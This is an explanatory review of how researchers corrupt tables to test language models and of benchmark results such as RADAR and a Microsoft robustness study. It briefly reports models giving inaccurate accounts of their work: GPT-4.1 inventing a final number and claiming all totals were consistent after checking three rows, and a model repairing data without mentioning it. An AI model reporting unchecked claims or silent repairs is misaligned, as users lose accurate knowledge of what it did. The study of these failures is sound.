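Hand-written rules are the simplest way to generate corruptions. *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* (2026), a study of programs that correct data, uses a typical set. Its missing-value operator empties the cell. Its typo operator inserts, deletes, replaces or transposes up to three characters, and never makes more edits than half the length of the value. Other operators add random noise to numbers or turn whole numbers into decimals.

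Such rules are easy to read and check, but they can turn a short code into another valid one. One edit to the ward code C2 might produce C9, which is not on the hospital's list, or C1, which is on it. A tester who wants an invalid category has to compare the result with the list and try again if the new code is valid.

A constraint-based generator starts from statements about what the data may never contain. The usual form is a denial constraint, which *Automatic Data Repair* (2023) defines as a ban on any row, or pair of rows, for which a set of comparisons all hold. Two constraints for hospital stays might be:

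- not (discharge date < admission date)
- not (stay number in row 1 = stay number in row 2, and weight in row 1 ≠ weight in row 2)

To create an error, the generator changes a cell so that all the comparisons in a constraint become true. For example, it might find two rows for the same stay and change the weight in one of them. The error then breaks a stated rule, so a program that checks the rule can find it.

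The best-known generator of this kind is BART, which Arocena, Glavic and colleagues present in *Messing Up with Bart*. They wanted to give users as much control as possible over the errors, but proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as databases grow. The problem is hard partly because changing a cell to break one rule can also break or restore another. BART therefore uses a faster method that handles millions of rows but can miss existing solutions.

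Many testers combine constraints with other rules. *REIN* (2023), a benchmark for data-cleaning programs, uses BART to control how many errors a table contains and how hard they are to repair. It also uses a separate library to add keyboard typos, placeholders, noise and swapped values.

### Errors learned from real data

The main complaint about rules and constraints is that the errors they produce look artificial. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which BART changes the film title "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" and the running time "142 min" to "142 mix", mistakes that people rarely make.

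Liu and colleagues trained a language model, TableEG, to produce more realistic errors. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and trained it further to generate, detect and correct errors, using 12 real datasets in which people had marked the cells containing errors. A tester supplies a clean table, an error rate and a mix of error types. The software then repeatedly shows the model part of the table and asks it for an error. The software applies the error only if the chosen cell has not already been changed and the new value differs from the old one.

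The TableEG paper compared TableEG with BART and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model used with prompting alone, on four datasets, two of which TableEG had not seen in training. For each generated error, it compared the change from right to wrong value with the changes in similar real errors, and kept the best match among 20.

| Measure (%) | TableEG | GPT-3.5 Turbo | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
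| Similarity to real errors, average over four datasets | 77.76 | 50.45 | 49.36 |
| Match in how errors spread over columns, flight data | 82.3 | 44.68 | 34.69 |
| Match in how errors spread over columns, beer data | 40.44 | 4.96 | 16.04 |

TableEG's lead in similarity shrank on the two unseen datasets. The similarity score also relies on TableEG's internal representation of text, which may favour the kinds of errors TableEG produces. The column figures avoid this problem, but they cover only datasets TableEG had trained on, and even among these its match on the beer data was poor.

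Liu and colleagues also ran existing error-detection programs on real and generated errors. If the generated errors are realistic, a program should do about equally well on both. In film data, a detector called Raha had an F1 score of 0.87 on generated errors and 0.92 on real ones. The F1 score combines the share of reports that are right with the share of errors found. In a marketing survey, Raha scored 0.59 on generated errors and 0.36 on real ones. A tester who relied on the generated marketing errors would have thought the detector much better than it was, although Liu and colleagues describe the overall agreement as close.

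These experiments suggest that a trained generator can imitate real errors better than BART can. They don't show how much the difference matters when a language model answers questions about the data, because Liu and colleagues tested only error-detection programs. GPT-3.5 is also too old to indicate how well a current model would do with a good prompt.

Realistic errors also make it harder to know the correct response. "Forrest GumX" is easy to repair, but TableEG may replace "Forrest Gump" with "The Truman Show", a real title that looks wrong only when compared with the director or year. The tester then has to check in each case whether the rest of the row is enough to determine the correct title. Hand-written operators aimed at a particular question are therefore safer for testing whether a model invents values, and records of real errors are most useful for deciding which fields to damage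 and how often. Error rates in the datasets that Liu and colleagues list range from 0.01% for sensor readings to 34.21% for business records, so no single rate is realistic for all of them.

### Why values are missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by which values go missing. Their names are easy to confuse, so one example will illustrate all three. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients. Fifty came for planned treatment and weigh 70 kg on average, and the other 50 came as emergencies and weigh 80 kg on average. The average for all 100 is 75 kg. In each case below, 20 weights are missing.

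Values are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap does not depend on any value in the record. For example, a computer fault might delete 20 weights regardless of whose they were. The remaining weights would still average about 75 kg.

Values are missing at random, in the statistical sense, when the chance of a gap depends only on data that is still present. Suppose staff were too busy to weigh 20 of the emergency patients, and chance determined which 20. If the other 30 still average 80 kg, the recorded weights average 73.75 kg. Because the table shows who came as an emergency, an analyst can average the two groups separately, then combine the averages in proportion to the number of patients in each group. This gives 75 kg again.

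Values are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the hidden value itself, even after accounting for the other fields. Suppose a ward has 100 patients and its scale cannot weigh the 20 heaviest, who average 110 kg. The other 80 average 66.25 kg, and nobody can tell from the recorded weights alone how far this is below the average for all 100.

| Mechanism | Missing weights | Average of recorded weights | Can the other fields correct it? |
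|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | Any 20 patients | About 75 kg | Little to correct |
| Depends on an observed field | 20 emergency patients | 73.75 kg | Yes, using the type of admission |
| Depends on the hidden value | The 20 heaviest patients | 66.25 kg | No |

Blanking weights at a uniform rate imitates only the computer fault. Suppose a tester blanks 20% of the weights at random, and the model ignores the blanks and reports that the patients average 75 kg. This is about right, so the model passes. On the real ward with the limited scale, the same model would report that the patients average 66.25 kg, which is almost 9 kg too low. A supported statement would be that the 80 recorded weights average 66.25 kg and that 20 are missing.

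A tester can easily reproduce the harder case, because the clean table shows which patients are heaviest. The expected response should depend on the information in the prompt. If the prompt mentions the scale's limit, the model should add that the true average is probably higher.

Uniform blanking also puts gaps in fields that are rarely empty in real records. Liu and colleagues note that missing values often cluster in optional fields. If a hospital's software requires an admission date for every stay, a test full of blank admission dates poorly represents that hospital's records.

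*Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* states that its errors depend on observed data and not on the hidden clean value. But its procedure samples cells according to a target rate, which is close to blanking cells completely at random unless the sampling also uses other fields. A tester should therefore publish the rule that selects the cells as well as the name of the mechanism.

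### Several errors in one record

Gu and colleagues inject each type of error separately, which makes it clear what caused a failure. Real records can have several errors at once, but when a tester combines errors, one injection can undo another.

Suppose a hospital stay begins on 4 March and lasts 5 days, and the tester changes the discharge date from 9 to 8 March to create a contradiction. If another operator then blanks the length of stay, the contradiction disappears, but the log still lists it, so the model would lose marks for not reporting it.

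In *Positional task conditioning for scalable defect detection across product families*, Satyadharma, Roccabruna and Khan (2026) test models that look for errors in Amazon's product catalogue, such as duplicate sizes or mixed unit systems. They use an injection planner that describes each injection by its conditions, its effects and the function that carries it out, then searches for an order in which the injections do not interfere with each other.

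For example, suppose a shirt comes in sizes S, M, L and XL. One injection adds "Extra Large" as a duplicate of XL, and another replaces XL with a chest measurement in inches. If the duplicate is added first, the replacement then removes XL, so "Extra Large" no longer duplicates anything. If the replacement comes first, there is no XL to duplicate, and the planner has to choose another size for one of the injections. If it replaces L instead of XL, both errors survive. Satyadharma and colleagues describe the planner only briefly and don't evaluate it separately, so how much it improves the test data is unknown.

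In the hospital example, no order works if both injections involve the length of stay, so the planner would have to reject the combination or move one of the errors. The tester should also work out the expected response again after the last injection, because two corruptions that are recoverable on their own may be unrecoverable together.

To measure the effect of combining two errors, the tester needs four versions of each record: a clean one, two with one error each, and one with both. If a model handles each error alone but fails when both are present, the combination caused the failure.

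Even well-planned synthetic errors can be too easy to detect. The best training method that Satyadharma and colleagues tried gave the small model Qwen3 8B an F1 score of 96.62% on synthetic product data but 84.23% on human-labelled real data. They attribute the difference to ambiguous cases in the real catalogue, where "Red" and "Red1" can be two different colours of the same product. Their generator works only from text and doesn't create such cases. Errors are also more common in the synthetic set (41% of items against 17%), which by itself tends to raise the F1 score.

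### When the test material is faulty

If a corruption operator silently fails, the records stay intact, the model answers them correctly, and the tester may conclude that the pipeline is robust. Other faults can make a good model look bad, as in an experiment that Ballı (2026) reports in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*.

Ballı studied LLM judges, language models that score the output of other systems. Each judge saw a passage with one faithful answer and one false answer, and had to pick the faithful one. Another language model had written the answers for the Turkish part of the test. One judge, GLM, chose correctly about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English, which suggested that it was much worse at judging Turkish.

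The result held up when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500. The small share of other languages in the training data of GLM's model family also seemed to explain it. In a further experiment, GLM scored 61% on Turkish items written by DeepSeek and 100% on items written by Gemini, so Ballı concluded that the judge and the writer interacted in some way.

Then Ballı read 20 of the items. The software had limited DeepSeek's false answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words), the same limit it applied to the judges. That was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B", but it cut DeepSeek's answers off almost immediately. Of the supposed false answers, 81.0% were the beginning of a conversational phrase such as "of course", 12.2% were exact copies of the faithful answer, and the remaining 6.8% were other fragments, so none was usable.

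| DeepSeek's Turkish items | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Valid false answers | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Average length of false answer | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
| GLM picks the faithful answer | 61% | 100% |

The apparent weakness in Turkish had disappeared. The truncated items had also made DeepSeek, acting as a judge, appear to prefer plain text when it actually preferred answers with a bullet point. It chose an answer with a bullet point over the same answer in plain text 43% of the time for very short Turkish answers, but 81% of the time for answers of 16 words or more.

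This is one fault in one pipeline, and Ballı changed both the prompt and the length limit to fix it. It still shows why a larger sample doesn't protect against bad test items, since using 500 truncated answers instead of 50 makes the result more precise but still wrong.

### Checks before the test

The easiest checks to run are programs that compare the clean and damaged versions. Ballı tested this on 50 sentences in which a rule was supposed to change a number, and made the rule skip 20 of them. The program correctly identified all 20 skipped sentences and all 30 real changes. This works because the rule starts from a known original. When a language model writes a false answer from scratch, such a comparison can't be used to determine whether the answer is complete or truncated.

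However, the texts can differ without the damage being useful. For example, changing 68 to 68.0 passes the comparison but leaves the weight the same. The program should also confirm that only the intended cells changed, that an invalid code is not on the list, that a contradiction still breaks its rule, and that the naive calculation gives a wrong result.

Another check is blind re-solving, in which a person or a separate system answers the question from the corrupted data without seeing the expected response. If the expected response is to abstain but the solver finds an answer the data supports, the tester has left some evidence in place. If two careful solvers reach different answers, the task may be ambiguous.

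A language model can check at scale whether corruptions change the answer, but it can also bias which cases are kept. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) creates examples of misread tables by swapping values between rows or columns, or by deleting a row. The model Qwen3-8B then solves each altered case three times, and the researchers keep only the cases in which the final answer changes. This removes harmless changes, but in a robustness test it would also remove cases in which the solver ignored the damage or repaired it without reporting it, which are the cases the tester wants to study. A program that performs a fixed calculation is a safer filter where one is available.

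Testers should expect to discard some corrupted records when they check them. *FormalRx* (2026), which covers translations of mathematics into a formal language, started with about 70,000 statements that a language model had corrupted. About 56,000 remained after a program rejected those that did not compile, and 52,521 after another language model checked the type of error. Mathematical statements are very different from patient records, but testers who report no rejected cases probably used weak checks.

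Human review catches problems that nobody thought to program a check for. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items for each combination of writer, language and prompt. To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, a reviewer needs to read 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. By the same formula, finding a fault that affects 1% of items would require reading 459. Reading a small sample is therefore a good way to find a broken operator, but not occasional mistakes. Satyadharma and colleagues had reviewers recheck 10% of their human labels blind, and found at least 98% of those accurate.

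The tester should also send some unchanged records through the whole process, including every step that opens, converts and saves the file. If the model performs worse on these than on the originals, something other than the intended corruption is causing the drop. The tester should also mix some of them, unmarked, with the damaged records to check whether the model raises false alarms.

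## Experiments in which the correct answer can still be recovered

Two studies test models on damaged tables from which one correct answer can still be recovered. In *RADAR*, which Gu and colleagues published in June 2025, the values themselves are wrong, missing or inconsistent. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, a team at Microsoft mostly misspelt values or moved them to the wrong place. The team's latest results are for models it accessed in May 2026.

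Most earlier tests only reordered a table's rows or columns, or altered them without changing their meaning. These tests showed whether a model read the table or relied on memory and position, but the tables contained no errors for the model to detect.

### RADAR's tasks and instructions

RADAR has 53 tasks based on 27 public tables about subjects such as health, education and sport. One task is to find the total number of passengers in a list of taxi rides, and another is to find the average body mass index of male non-smokers. The full benchmark has 2,980 cases and 260 operators, each of which changes at most 10% of a table's rows.

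Most of the published scores come from a smaller set of 313 cases, which has 53 clean tables and 260 damaged ones. Each table has 10 columns and about 8,000 tokens. One of the taxi tables of this size has 171 rows.

Gu and colleagues tested every model in two ways. In direct answering, the model receives the whole table as text and must answer without running code. In the other condition, it also gets a Python shell and can take up to five steps, running code and reading the results before it submits an answer. The answer must match the reference exactly, except that a decimal may be off by one in the last place.

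In both conditions, the prompt warned the model about all five types of damage in the benchmark and gave examples of each. It also told the model to correct flawed data where the table made that reasonable and to discard the row otherwise. Gu and colleagues did not run the models without this warning, and a pipeline that omits it might do worse.

### Scores by type of damage

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine models, all versions from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which write out long working before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3 27B are general-purpose models.

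| Model | Method | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Direct | 83.0 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 73.6 | 32.1 |
| o4-mini | Code | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Direct | 71.7 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Code | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 17.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
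| GPT-4.1 | Code | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Direct | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Code | 75.5 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 14.3 |

Using code, o4-mini answered every question correctly on the clean tables, but only 50.9% when data was missing and 41.1% when the table contained logical inconsistencies. Its accuracy averaged about 62% over the five types of damage, a loss of 38 percentage points. Gu and colleagues write that its performance "drops by 59%" on damaged tables, but that is the loss in percentage points on logical inconsistencies, the type it handled worst.

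The o4-mini results with code are the easiest to interpret. The model solved the clean version of every task, so its failures on the damaged versions are very probably due to the damage. The GPT-4.1 results without code are much less informative, because the model failed 83% of the clean tasks.

In one published run, GPT-4.1 failed on clean data. The task was to find the average cost per mile of 171 taxi rides. The model calculated the cost per mile for ten rides, got an average of 6.80, and then gave 7.13 as its final answer, citing the "overall distribution". Nothing in its working leads to 7.13, so the model invented the number. It also stated that every total in the table was consistent, although it had shown this for only three rows.

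When the models used code, logical inconsistencies produced the lowest score for seven of the nine. A model has to compare fields or rows to find these errors, and a program can process contradictory dates without raising an error. Formatting errors were easier for most models, probably because they are more likely to interrupt a calculation. For example, when some film revenues ended in the word "dollars", DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, detected the text and wrote code to remove it.

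Each score in the table is based on about 50 questions, so one question is worth about two points and small differences mean little. The margin of error for o4-mini's 41.1% is about 13 points in either direction, which is too wide to show that logical inconsistencies are harder for this model than missing data. The fall from 100% is far outside that margin.

### Why code helps less with damage than with arithmetic

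Running code raised GPT-4.1's score by 81 points on clean tables, but by only about 25 points on tables with missing data and 18 on tables with logical inconsistencies. Code does the arithmetic reliably once the model has decided what to calculate, but the model still has to detect problems such as a rank that contradicts a finishing time.

Gu and colleagues compared results on only the tasks that a model had solved on the clean table. On the damaged versions of those tasks, neither using code nor working without it had a consistent advantage across models and types of damage. Much of the benefit of code in the full results therefore comes from tasks that the model could not calculate without code even with clean data.

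Models with code also tended to apply standard cleaning routines without identifying the actual problem. In one run, on a task about the speed of a tracked motion, a single script did the following:

- turned anything that was not a number into a blank
- deleted incomplete rows and repeated times
- discarded speeds far outside the middle half of the data.

The model wrote all of this before it had any results. A routine like this works well when the damaged rows should be dropped, but it fails when the table contains the evidence needed to repair them.

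Suppose four patients stayed in hospital for 5, 3, 8 and 6 days. The tester blanks the 6 but leaves that patient's admission and discharge dates in place. The correct average is still 5.5 days. A script that deletes incomplete rows gives 5.33, and so does the usual averaging function in pandas, the Python library that RADAR's models used, because it skips blanks. To get 5.5, the model has to work out the missing value from the two dates.

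RADAR's results show this pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four reasoning models on the 102 cases that require deriving or replacing a value and the 105 that require dropping rows.

| Model | Derive, direct | Derive, code | Drop, direct | Drop, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.5 | 56.2 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 66.7 |
| o3-mini | 31.4 | 35.6 | 25.8 | 37.3 |
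| o4-mini | 47.6 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 67.6 |

Without code, the two kinds of repair were about equally hard. With code, DeepSeek-R1 gained 40 points on dropping rows but less than 9 on deriving values, while o4-mini gained almost 19 points on dropping rows and did slightly worse on deriving values. Dropping rows with a blank takes one line of Python, but deriving a value requires knowing how the columns are related.

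Longer reasoning generally helped models that answered directly, but helped less when models had code. In a follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, models with code scored 39.0 to 59.1 points higher on tables that people had already repaired than on tables with the errors marked, which suggests that the repair itself is a large part of the difficulty.

### Larger tables

Gu and colleagues used ten of the tasks to measure the effect of table size. They made versions of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, each with 5, 10 or 20 columns.

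Without code, accuracy fell steadily as the tables grew, to close to zero at 16,000 tokens. At any given number of tokens, the models did better on wide tables with few rows than on narrow ones with many. In their working, they tended to go through the table one row at a time, so more rows meant more calculations and more chances to make a mistake.

With code, accuracy barely changed with table size, because a script is the same length for 50 rows as for 500, so the decline without code probably came more from the amount of arithmetic than from damage being harder to spot. Anyone testing a pipeline that does not run code should use tables as long as the ones it will receive, since a good score on 20 rows may not hold for 200. The models are from early 2025, so the exact length at which accuracy collapsed is out of date.

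### Misspelt, shifted and merged tables

The damage in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* imitates the errors that occur when people scan documents or copy tables between formats. The researchers started with 500 questions about Wikipedia tables and used programs to produce 3,891 damaged variants. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, removed variants in which the damage broke the table's meaning or did not affect how to calculate the answer, leaving 640. Five people then reviewed these and accepted 506 questions, based on 316 tables.

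The 506 questions have two broad kinds of damage. Semantic damage changes how a value or label reads, as when a scanner turns a 0 into an O. Structural damage mostly changes where the values are, for instance by moving a column down a row.

The selection of cases may be biased. Claude Opus 4.5 filtered the cases for suitability, and one of the models tested was its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If the two models process tables in similar ways, the filter may have kept cases that suit Opus 4.6. The human reviewers could only reject bad cases, so any good ones that the filter had removed stayed out.

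The researchers supplied the tables as text, as an image or as an uploaded file. For text and images, they tested the models with and without the ability to run code. A model that received only the file had to open it with code. They ran each of the five conditions with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned of possible damage.

The table gives the approximate percentage of correct answers over all 506 questions, calculated from the study's scores for each type of damage.

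| Table supplied as | GPT-5.4, no warning | GPT-5.4, warning | Opus 4.6, no warning | Opus 4.6, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File, with code | 65 | 74 | 75 | 83 |
| Text, no code | 61 | 64 | 72 | 76 |
| Text, with code | 65 | 74 | 79 | 84 |
| Image, no code | 58 | 60 | 63 | 68 |
| Image, with code | 66 | 72 | 75 | 84 |

The study's abstract gives a figure of 68%, which matches the average of the ten results obtained without a warning. The individual results vary widely, with GPT-5.4 scoring 58% from images without code and Opus 4.6 scoring 79% from text with code. A hospital that sends scanned forms to GPT-5.4 would expect too much if it relied on the average.

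Both models did better with code in every comparison. This seems to conflict with RADAR, but some of the gain may again come from better arithmetic. In an earlier version of the study, with 50 expert-written questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy on clean text tables rose from 48% without code to 96% with it. The overall scores on damaged tables don't distinguish better calculation from better repair.

Some types of damage were also much harder to handle than others. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models received text and could run code.

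| Damage | Questions | GPT-5.4, no warning | GPT-5.4, warning | Opus 4.6, no warning | Opus 4.6, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 101 | 64 | 79 | 79 | 91 |
| Stray characters | 38 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Label mismatch | 32 | 53 | 69 | 75 | 81 |
| Swapped decimal separators | 70 | 74 | 86 | 90 | 91 |
| Vertical shift | 61 | 36 | 36 | 52 | 57 |
| Horizontal shift | 56 | 73 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
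| Merged content | 95 | 57 | 65 | 67 | 75 |
| Split content | 31 | 94 | 90 | 87 | 94 |
| Footnote markers | 22 | 68 | 64 | 77 | 82 |

Some of the failures on look-alike characters may be faithful copies of the damaged text. If the answer to a question is "Scotland" and the damaged table has "5cot1and", a model that copies the cell exactly gets no mark, because the reference answer comes from the original table. The same score can therefore result from misreading the damaged cell or from copying it correctly.

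Models trained specifically for tables did much worse than the general ones. Without a warning, for example, TableLLM got none of the horizontal shifts right and about 3% of the vertical ones. The researchers suggest that such training leads models to treat a table as correct.

### Vertical shifts

Vertical shifts, which leave values beside the wrong row label, were the hardest type of damage for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in every condition.

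| Table supplied as | GPT-5.4, no warning | GPT-5.4, warning | Opus 4.6, no warning | Opus 4.6, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File, with code | 41 | 43 | 57 | 70 |
| Text, no code | 26 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Text, with code | 36 | 36 | 52 | 57 |
| Image, no code | 30 | 28 | 38 | 43 |
| Image, with code | 36 | 34 | 52 | 64 |

The best result, 70%, came from Opus 4.6 with an uploaded file and a warning.

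A horizontal shift is usually easier to see, because a single row with a ward code in the weight column reveals it. After a vertical shift, the weight column still contains only weights, so a model has to look at the whole column to find the blank and the leftover value.

The researchers think that training encourages models to focus on the headers and the first few rows, where shifted values may not be visible. They also found that models often treated the damage as a cleaning problem and removed blank cells or misaligned columns instead of moving the values back. In patient records, this would be worse than an ordinary gap. If a model deletes the one patient whose weight seems to be missing, the table looks complete even though all the other patients still have somebody else's weight.

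### Training models to repair tables

The Microsoft team also tried to teach the skill to two small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 4B. They combined damaged and clean tables to make 824 examples, using 647 for training and validation and 177 for testing. They kept the damaged and clean versions of each table in the same group so that no test table appeared in the training data.

Each training answer followed a fixed sequence in which the model scanned the table, calculated the answer and stated it. If something looked wrong, the model added a step to flag the problem and another to repair it, either during the scan or when it reached a damaged cell in the calculation. The training example had neither step if the table was clean or the damage did not affect the answer.

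Besides improving accuracy, this format makes the model write down its repairs, so the operator can see them. The clean examples should also discourage the model from finding faults where there are none. But the format teaches the model not to mention damage that is irrelevant to the question, which is unhelpful if the operator also wants to learn about errors in the database.

The training and test examples contain the same nine types of damage. An improvement on the test set could therefore come from learning those nine patterns, and would not show that the models can repair other types. TableLLM and similar existing table models scored low, which is a reason to be cautious about specialised training in general, although they did not have this particular training.

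### The effect of a warning

The warning in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* was a single additional instruction to correct structural or semantic inconsistencies before the analysis. The instruction included shifted rows and columns as examples.

Overall accuracy rose in all ten comparisons for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, by 5 to 10 points when the models could run code and by 2 to 5 points when they could not. The difference may arise because models can use code to inspect a table for suspected problems and rearrange it.

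Although the warning mentioned shifted columns, it helped more with look-alike characters, which it did not mention. Accuracy on look-alike characters rose by 8 to 19 points in every condition. On vertical shifts, GPT-5.4 hardly improved and did slightly worse in three of the five conditions. The researchers suggest that a warning can lead a model to rearrange a table too much, but the losses amount to one or two questions out of 61 and could easily be chance. A model that is looking for errors can apparently correct a misread character more easily than it can realign a column.

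A warning can also lead a model to deal with the damage earlier without improving its answers. For the earlier version with 50 questions, the researchers examined the successful runs of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The model dealt with the damage before its main calculation in 47% of these runs without a warning and 86% with one. Its overall accuracy on the damaged tables nevertheless fell from 60% to 54%, a difference of three questions.

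RADAR cannot measure the effect of a warning, because every prompt included one. It does show that a detailed warning is not enough, since o4-mini with code got about half of the missing-data cases wrong even though the prompt described missing data and explained how to handle it. The model got every clean table right under the same prompt, so the warning did not cause it to "correct" sound data in a way that changed the answer.

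The two studies also require different kinds of repair. In the Microsoft tables, the original information is mostly still there, so a warned model has to reread it or put it back in place. In RADAR, the model often has to decide whether the evidence supports a new value or whether to leave out the row. A warning may help less with that decision, but the studies used different models and tables, so comparing their scores can't show whether it does.

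### Models released since September 2026

A search in October 2026 found no scores on tests with recoverable damage for models released since September. The figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are therefore the most recent for this type of test, and newer models may do better.

Two related benchmarks cover more recent models. In results from August 2026, Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 was the most robust of eight models to changes that leave the data correct. *Argo-Bench* (October 2026) tests models on business data workflows. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall, and GPT-6 Astra led in forecasting. These rankings cover whole workflows, so they cannot replace a test on data with known damage. Opus 5.5 gained 17.0 points when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium, so anyone who repeats RADAR with a new model should report that setting along with the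 score.

### What a wrong number can mean

A wrong answer in these experiments can come from a missed error, a different but defensible repair, or a mistake in the calculation.

RADAR's table of film couples illustrates all three. The task is to find the average age difference among couples in which the man is at least 15 years older than the woman. Five of the 53 relevant rows have impossible values, such as 105 years for Gene Kelly and Leslie Caron. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without code, found all five and corrected them from the birth years. It first added the differences up to 1,126, then corrected the total to 1,112 when it checked its work, and gave the right average.

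| What the model does | Average difference (years) | RADAR's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculates the five values and adds correctly | 20.98 | Correct |
| Recalculates the five values but keeps the first total | 21.25 | Wrong |
| Drops the five rows | 21.21 | Wrong |
| Uses the five values as they stand | 29.09 | Wrong |

Without the second check, Gemini would have got the same mark as a model that noticed nothing. Dropping the rows is also defensible. The instructions in RADAR's prompt are to correct data when reasonable, but to discard the row if the data "is irrecoverable or suspect", and an age difference of 105 years is suspect. Gu and colleagues tried to write tasks with one objectively right response, and they acknowledge that their design leaves out situations with several plausible corrections, but the instruction to discard suspect rows still leaves some room for disagreement.

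Calculation errors occur even when the model can run code. In a RADAR task about nurses, the table had missing data, and o4-mini's Python code returned the correct figure of 52,786. The model then redid the problem in its own reasoning and submitted 51,738. RADAR counts this case as a failure on missing data, although the model had handled the missing data properly.

A tester can recover some of this information by calculating in advance what each common mistake would produce, as in the table above. An answer of 29.09 would be strong evidence that the model used the impossible values. An answer of 21.21 would be harder to interpret, because the model may have examined the five rows and rejected them, or run a standard outlier filter without looking at them. The tester would have to read the model's working or code to tell which it did.

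The scores also don't measure how often models invent numbers. A model that averages the five impossible values gives a false answer, but one calculated from numbers in the table. GPT-4.1's answer of 7.13 for the taxi rides had no such basis. Both would count as wrong. RADAR's prompt for direct answering makes guesses like the second more likely because it requires a final answer.

In these experiments, a correct answer is stronger evidence that the model made a repair, but it doesn't show whether the model told the user. The Microsoft team used a language model to check the reasoning behind 278 correct answers from the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The reasoning described a repair in 93.88% of them. The researchers read the other 17 and found that the model had made a repair each time without mentioning it. Even when the reasoning describes the repair, many pipelines pass on only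 the final answer, so the user may never learn that the table was damaged.

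## Tests of whether models find errors and know how to handle them

A model can give a wrong answer because it missed an error in the data or because it found the error but handled it badly. A better error detector would help only in the first case. Testers can separate the two by testing each step on its own. To test detection, they ask the model only to list the rows with errors. To test handling, they mark the errors and ask for the answer. To test the calculation alone, they supply a table that people have already repaired. Zhang and colleagues ran all three tests in August and September 2026, using damaged tables from RADAR.

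### Critical cells and complete discovery

Some errors in a table have no bearing on the question, so the researchers first had to define which ones a model should find. Let *E* be the set of cells with an error that a person can verify, and *D*(*Q*) the set of cells whose values can affect the answer to question *Q*. The critical cells, *C*, are those in both sets:

*C* = *E* ∩ *D*(*Q*)

For a question about average weight, for instance, a correct weight is in *D*(*Q*) but not in *E*, so it is not critical. A critical row has at least one critical cell.

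Four paid students, working in pairs, reviewed 154 damaged tables, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. They found 1,162 critical rows in 141 of the tables. For each critical row, they recorded either a correction that the table supports or a decision to remove the row.

The complete discovery rate is the percentage of attempts in which a model lists every critical row. The 141 tables average about eight critical rows each, and a model that finds seven out of eight gets no credit for that attempt. This is strict but reasonable, because a single missed weight of 680 kg is enough to distort an average. However, the rate ignores false alarms, so a model that listed every row would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report precision, the share of listed rows that are critical.

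### The position of the errors

Row order does not affect an average, so it should not affect which errors a model finds. To test whether it does, the researchers took 60 of the reviewed tables, 12 for each of RADAR's five types of damage. They moved the critical rows as a block to five positions from top to bottom, and repeated this with three different orders of the other rows. Each model therefore saw 900 tables per method. In one method, it listed the errors in a single response. In the other, it inspected the table with Python over up to five responses.

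The models were Qwen Plus from Alibaba, MiniMax-M2.5 from the Chinese company MiniMax, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The table gives their complete discovery rates, with the 95% confidence interval for each difference.

| Model | Method | Errors first (%) | Errors last (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | Direct | 61.1 | 72.8 | 11.7 (4.0 to 20.2) |
| Qwen Plus | Code | 66.1 | 73.3 | 7.2 (-0.6 to 15.8) |
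| MiniMax-M2.5 | Direct | 47.8 | 59.4 | 11.7 (4.6 to 19.1) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Code | 38.3 | 43.3 | 5.0 (-2.6 to 13.6) |
| GPT-5 Mini | Direct | 43.9 | 60.6 | 16.7 (8.1 to 26.9) |
| GPT-5 Mini | Code | 68.9 | 72.2 | 3.3 (-3.5 to 10.3) |

Without code, all three models did clearly better when the errors came last. With code, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance. One likely reason is that a line of Python can check a whole column at once, wherever the errors are.

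GPT-5 Mini improved at each step as the errors moved down the table, but MiniMax without code already reached 60.6% when the errors were in the second of the five positions, so it did poorly mainly when they were at the very top. MiniMax scored low with code because 207 of its 900 submissions were invalid and the researchers counted these as failures.

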